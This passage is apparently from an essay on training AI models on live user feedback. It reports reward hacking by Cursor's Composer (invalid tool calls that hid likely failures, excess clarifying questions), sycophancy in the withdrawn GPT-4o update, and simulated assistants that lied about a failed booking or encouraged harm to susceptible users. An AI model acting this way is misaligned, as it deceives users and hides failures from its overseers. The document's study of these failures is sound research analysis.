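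In these simulations, the attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from a coin toss, so all careful users had the same taste. Real users' tastes differ, and someone who consistently likes the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless and be filtered out. Cai and Li point out that choices alone cannot distinguish different taste from inattention. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with m at 0.6, or barely attentive with m at 1. They suggest grouping similar users or taking the requests into account. Without a correction like this, the method could remove the differences in taste that make users' own judgements worth collecting.

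### Programmers choosing in their own editors

Copilot Arena recorded real choices between two suggestions. Programmers pressed Tab to accept the upper suggestion, pressed Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or kept typing to ignore both. They chose the upper suggestion 86% of the time, even though the order was random.

The random order prevents this habit from favouring any model, but the votes are still less informative. If 72% of votes went to the upper suggestion regardless of content, and the other 28% were careful choices split evenly between the two positions, the upper suggestion would receive the observed 86%. The habitual votes would then be random between the two models, so average attentiveness in Cai and Li's formula would be 0.28. A model that would win 70% of careful comparisons would win only 56% of the recorded ones. By the formula for random flips, the 11,604 votes would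 carry about as much information as 900 careful ones.

But the programmers took a median of 6 seconds to accept the upper suggestion and 9 to accept the lower one, so they were not simply pressing the easier key. Perhaps they read the upper suggestion first and accepted it if it was good enough. If so, many votes show only that a suggestion was acceptable, whereas the Bradley-Terry model treats each vote as a judgement that the chosen suggestion was better. Cai and Li's method also could not easily identify the careful programmers, because programmers cast only about seven votes each on average.

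Chi and colleagues used the votes to rank ten models and compared the result with other rankings. The rank correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with its general ranking, and 0.10 or lower with three coding benchmarks that score models automatically. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so even the closest match could be due to chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that human judgement in one setting predicts human judgement in another better than a benchmark does.

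The rankings may also differ because the tasks do. Only 2.6% of the coding requests in Chatbot Arena ask a model to fill a gap in existing code, which is most of what the add-on does. The kind of work also mattered within Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues found large differences in 28 of a possible 90 win rates when they compared algorithm problems with website and server development, but in only 6 when they compared Python with other programming languages.

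Paid programmers who judged the same suggestions might therefore have produced a similar ranking. eBay could make this kind of comparison because three experts rated the same titles as its shoppers. The comparison is harder with code from people's own editors, because much of it is private. Chi and colleagues let users withhold their code and released only a small set of hand-checked examples.

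## What happened when assistants were trained on their users' reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each described training an assistant on its own users' reactions. All three ran A/B tests, so the results were judged by people using the assistant for their own purposes. But an A/B test measures only what the company records. A rise in thumbs-up ratings means users approve of the new version more, but it may not serve them any better. This difference between approval and benefit mattered in all three cases.

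### Hearts at Meta

To choose which reaction to reward in training, Han and colleagues checked which first-day reactions were associated with still using Meta's assistant in the second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They took this as a sign that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction. But people who already like a chatbot will both send hearts and come back, so earning more hearts may not make anyone stay.

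They then trained a small language model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time but useless. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts to 10% of the million training examples.

The resulting reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. eBay's reward model, by contrast, could barely predict star ratings.

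Han and colleagues combined this model with two others, trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
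| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain is convincing, but the 9.7% gain is less so because the margin of error puts it anywhere from about 1% to 19%. That calculation treats every request as independent. Since one enthusiastic user can send many hearts, the real range is probably wider and could include zero.

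Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The version with the most weight on hearts also began ending conversations needlessly, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the milder version, but in one of their examples it answers a greeting with a farewell.

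The goodbyes explain little of the gain, so Meta could have removed every needless one and kept nearly all the extra hearts. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, so raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the other 26 points probably came from the warmer tone.

The helpfulness scores suggest a small loss for users. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer to the most heart-seeking version's about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the milder version. These are a reward model's estimates of what annotators would choose, and users who want company may reasonably care more about warmth. The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a cheerful but false answer could earn a high score.

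Han and colleagues report no A/B test figures on whether users stayed longer. Their analysis gives little reason to expect a visible effect. If the first-day measure is hearts per reply, a 28% rise adds only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version had got through testing, but it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined changes to memory and more recent data with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

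OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to launch the update.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

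OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make ChatGPT sycophantic. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback such as thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

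OpenAI changed several things at once, and its post does not compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how sycophantic the update would have been without it. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, which let Han and colleagues attribute the extra hearts to that weight.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn better ratings, then tested it partly on its ratings. Experiments with scripted teachers have the same weakness, and using real people doesn't remove it if the test measures the reaction the system was trained to produce.

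In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure this. In the later post, OpenAI committed to more specific changes, including tests for sycophancy before release and an optional trial phase for interested users. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

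### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, edits programmers' files and runs commands for them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains it on live use. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from interactions with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on standard tests and releases the new version.

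Because updates are this fast, users are nearly always reacting to the version that Cursor is training. This helps avoid a problem Christiano and colleagues had with Pong, where the system learned only part of the goal when it got feedback only at the start. Frequent updates don't make the feedback less noisy, though, and Jackson and colleagues still need large batches of data to see progress.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. These measures reflect benefit to the user better than a heart reaction does, because a programmer who keeps an edit has to work with it afterwards. But an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug in it. Response time also fell by 10.3%, and shorter waits may reduce complaints even if the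 code is no better.

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking. In one case, the problem involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make to do things like read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

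In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and asking let it avoid a penalty. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking, so it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

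In both cases, Composer learned to keep its likely failures from being judged. Selective response usually occurs because users choose when to give feedback, but here the system influenced which of its work received any. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because those failures would still have been left out.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. When a model games a simulated benchmark, the result is just a higher score, while real users with work to do are less forgiving. By their account, though, it was monitoring that caught the excess of questions, not users' complaints. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but such a reward is hard to design.

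Synthetic tasks can cause problems similar to those from live feedback. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and reported in May 2026 that this could cause unexpected reward hacking.

### When only a few users reward harm

Unlike needless goodbyes and a falling number of edits, harm to a small group of users may not show up in overall statistics. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its answers, and it learned to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

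In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, so the assistant learned to encourage them. Only a few rounds of training were needed to undo the model's safe behaviour in these settings.

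Most real users would probably not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful answers. Background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on telling the model that the users were gullible.

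An A/B test would do little to reveal this. If 2% of users switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up and nobody else changed, the company would see approval rise by 2 points, a small improvement. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

Two remedies worked only partly. Even when conventional safety data made up three quarters of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in that weather.

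The study involved no real people, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so it does not show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback is not representative, and that the setting where the assistant advises people on risky actions is unrealistic. They argue that their findings still matter even if only a small minority of real users give such feedback. The model was also much weaker than those of 2026, which might be better at recognising vulnerable users and the harm in exploiting them.

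By their argument, paid annotators also have an advantage over users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A user reveals a lot about themselves in conversation, which helps an assistant personalise its answers but also helps it find that person's weaknesses. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, lose some of this protection.

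### Asking again after the consequences

A customer who is wrongly told that their flight is booked is satisfied only until they reach the airport. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends partly on the user's prediction of how things will turn out, so an assistant can raise the rating by making the user too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the user knows the outcome, when there is less for the assistant to distort.

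Liang and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose that people can accurately judge how well things have gone so far. They compare two assistants after seeing N steps of the consequences, and later steps count for progressively less. The error in the measured difference between the assistants is then at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total is at most 10. The error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40, so a short wait may not be enough when important consequences come late.

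Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what the user would do after the conversation and what would follow, and then collected a simulated rating. Much of their training took place in an imaginary shop. When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant learned to make false claims, such as that a product had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and actual benefit.

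They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement to meet and could ask the assistant about a product's features and price before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it. The human results in *RLHS* (2025) are these:

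| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit ("true utility") | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An A/B test that used only the first rating would have shown no clear difference between the assistants. The assistant trained on immediate ratings left people with nearly three times as much regret, but they could not have known this when they rated it.

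One assistant did well with people even though it was trained entirely on simulated feedback. The other also learned from simulated ratings, but it did badly because of when the simulated judge gave them, not because the judge was simulated.

The test made hindsight easy, though, because the requirement was clear, the outcome was certain, and participants learned it within the same session. Someone who asks for career advice may not know for years whether it was good, and even then can't see how the alternative would have gone. The method also relies on a language model to predict the consequences, while the proof applies to consequences that people observe accurately. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated chains of events, and they report no deployment.

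The closest example in real use is a system that ranks sales leads, described in *SalesLoop* (2026). It learns from how sales turn out. In a 160-day trial in two provinces, salespeople who used it converted 4.7% more leads than a control group in one province and 8.7% more in the other. The system is not a chat assistant, and its feedback is unusually simple because a sale either happens or doesn't. A sale is a good measure of benefit to the salesperson, but it doesn't show whether the buyer was later happy with the purchase.

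### High ratings for misleading conversations

Experiments with human participants now provide evidence that users' approval of an assistant can rise while their judgement gets worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns.

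People rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. They also became more convinced they were right, by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live ones.

The two designs have different weaknesses. Nobody knew who was at fault in the live conversations, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right. In the imagined disputes, the consensus was that the participants were wrong, but they had no relationship to lose. Cheng and colleagues also compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments show that people's ratings favour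 affirmation over criticism, but they don't show how people would rate a tactful reply that left open who was at fault.

Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service of Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. They looked for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. In a week's sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

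They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true across topics, so people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones can't fully explain it.

The most informative conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values or accepted its moral judgements in place of their own. Sharma and colleagues explain that users in the low-rated cases often expressed regret. Some, for example, had sent messages the assistant had drafted and later felt that the words were not their own. This fits the hindsight experiment,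 because people rated the assistant lower once they recognised the harm.

These are correlations among people who chose to give a rating. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant. A language model classified the conversations, and it makes mistakes. Still, if such conversations had felt bad to users at the time, we would expect below-average ratings.

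High ratings would do harm only if they shaped the model. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model's scores to choose among them. This did not change the share of harmful answers much, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference seen in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

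### What live feedback finds

Users' reactions are still useful. Offline tests can check only for problems that someone has thought of, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test before its GPT-4o launch. Two days of general use revealed what its tests had missed. OpenAI also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A simulated user based on the previous year's conversations would probably have rarely asked for such advice.

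Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for training. Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer, and every simulated user introduces errors. Real users make their own requests and react to what the assistant actually did. Their complaints seem especially useful because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was pleasant.

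Companies can also use reactions without training on them. Han and colleagues suggest using their heart model to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This carries less risk than using it as a reward, because the assistant isn't trained to exploit the model's errors. Developers could still cause a milder version of this problem if they try many candidates and release the one that scores highest.

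In 2026, the developers that describe their methods combine live reactions with other sources. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training assistants, but that developers now often add synthetic data based on written principles. Cursor trains on both live use and synthetic tasks. If one source rewards flattery, another may counteract it, as OpenAI's main reward signal did until the update weakened it.

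When tasks take longer, users' approval may better reflect whether the work helped them. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future coding agents to work for several hours before anyone checks on them. Feedback will then be rarer, but each judgement will cover a finished piece of work. A programmer who can run the finished program has some of the hindsight that Liang and colleagues had to simulate, but someone who asks whether to leave their partner will still have to rate the answer before knowing how the decision turns out.
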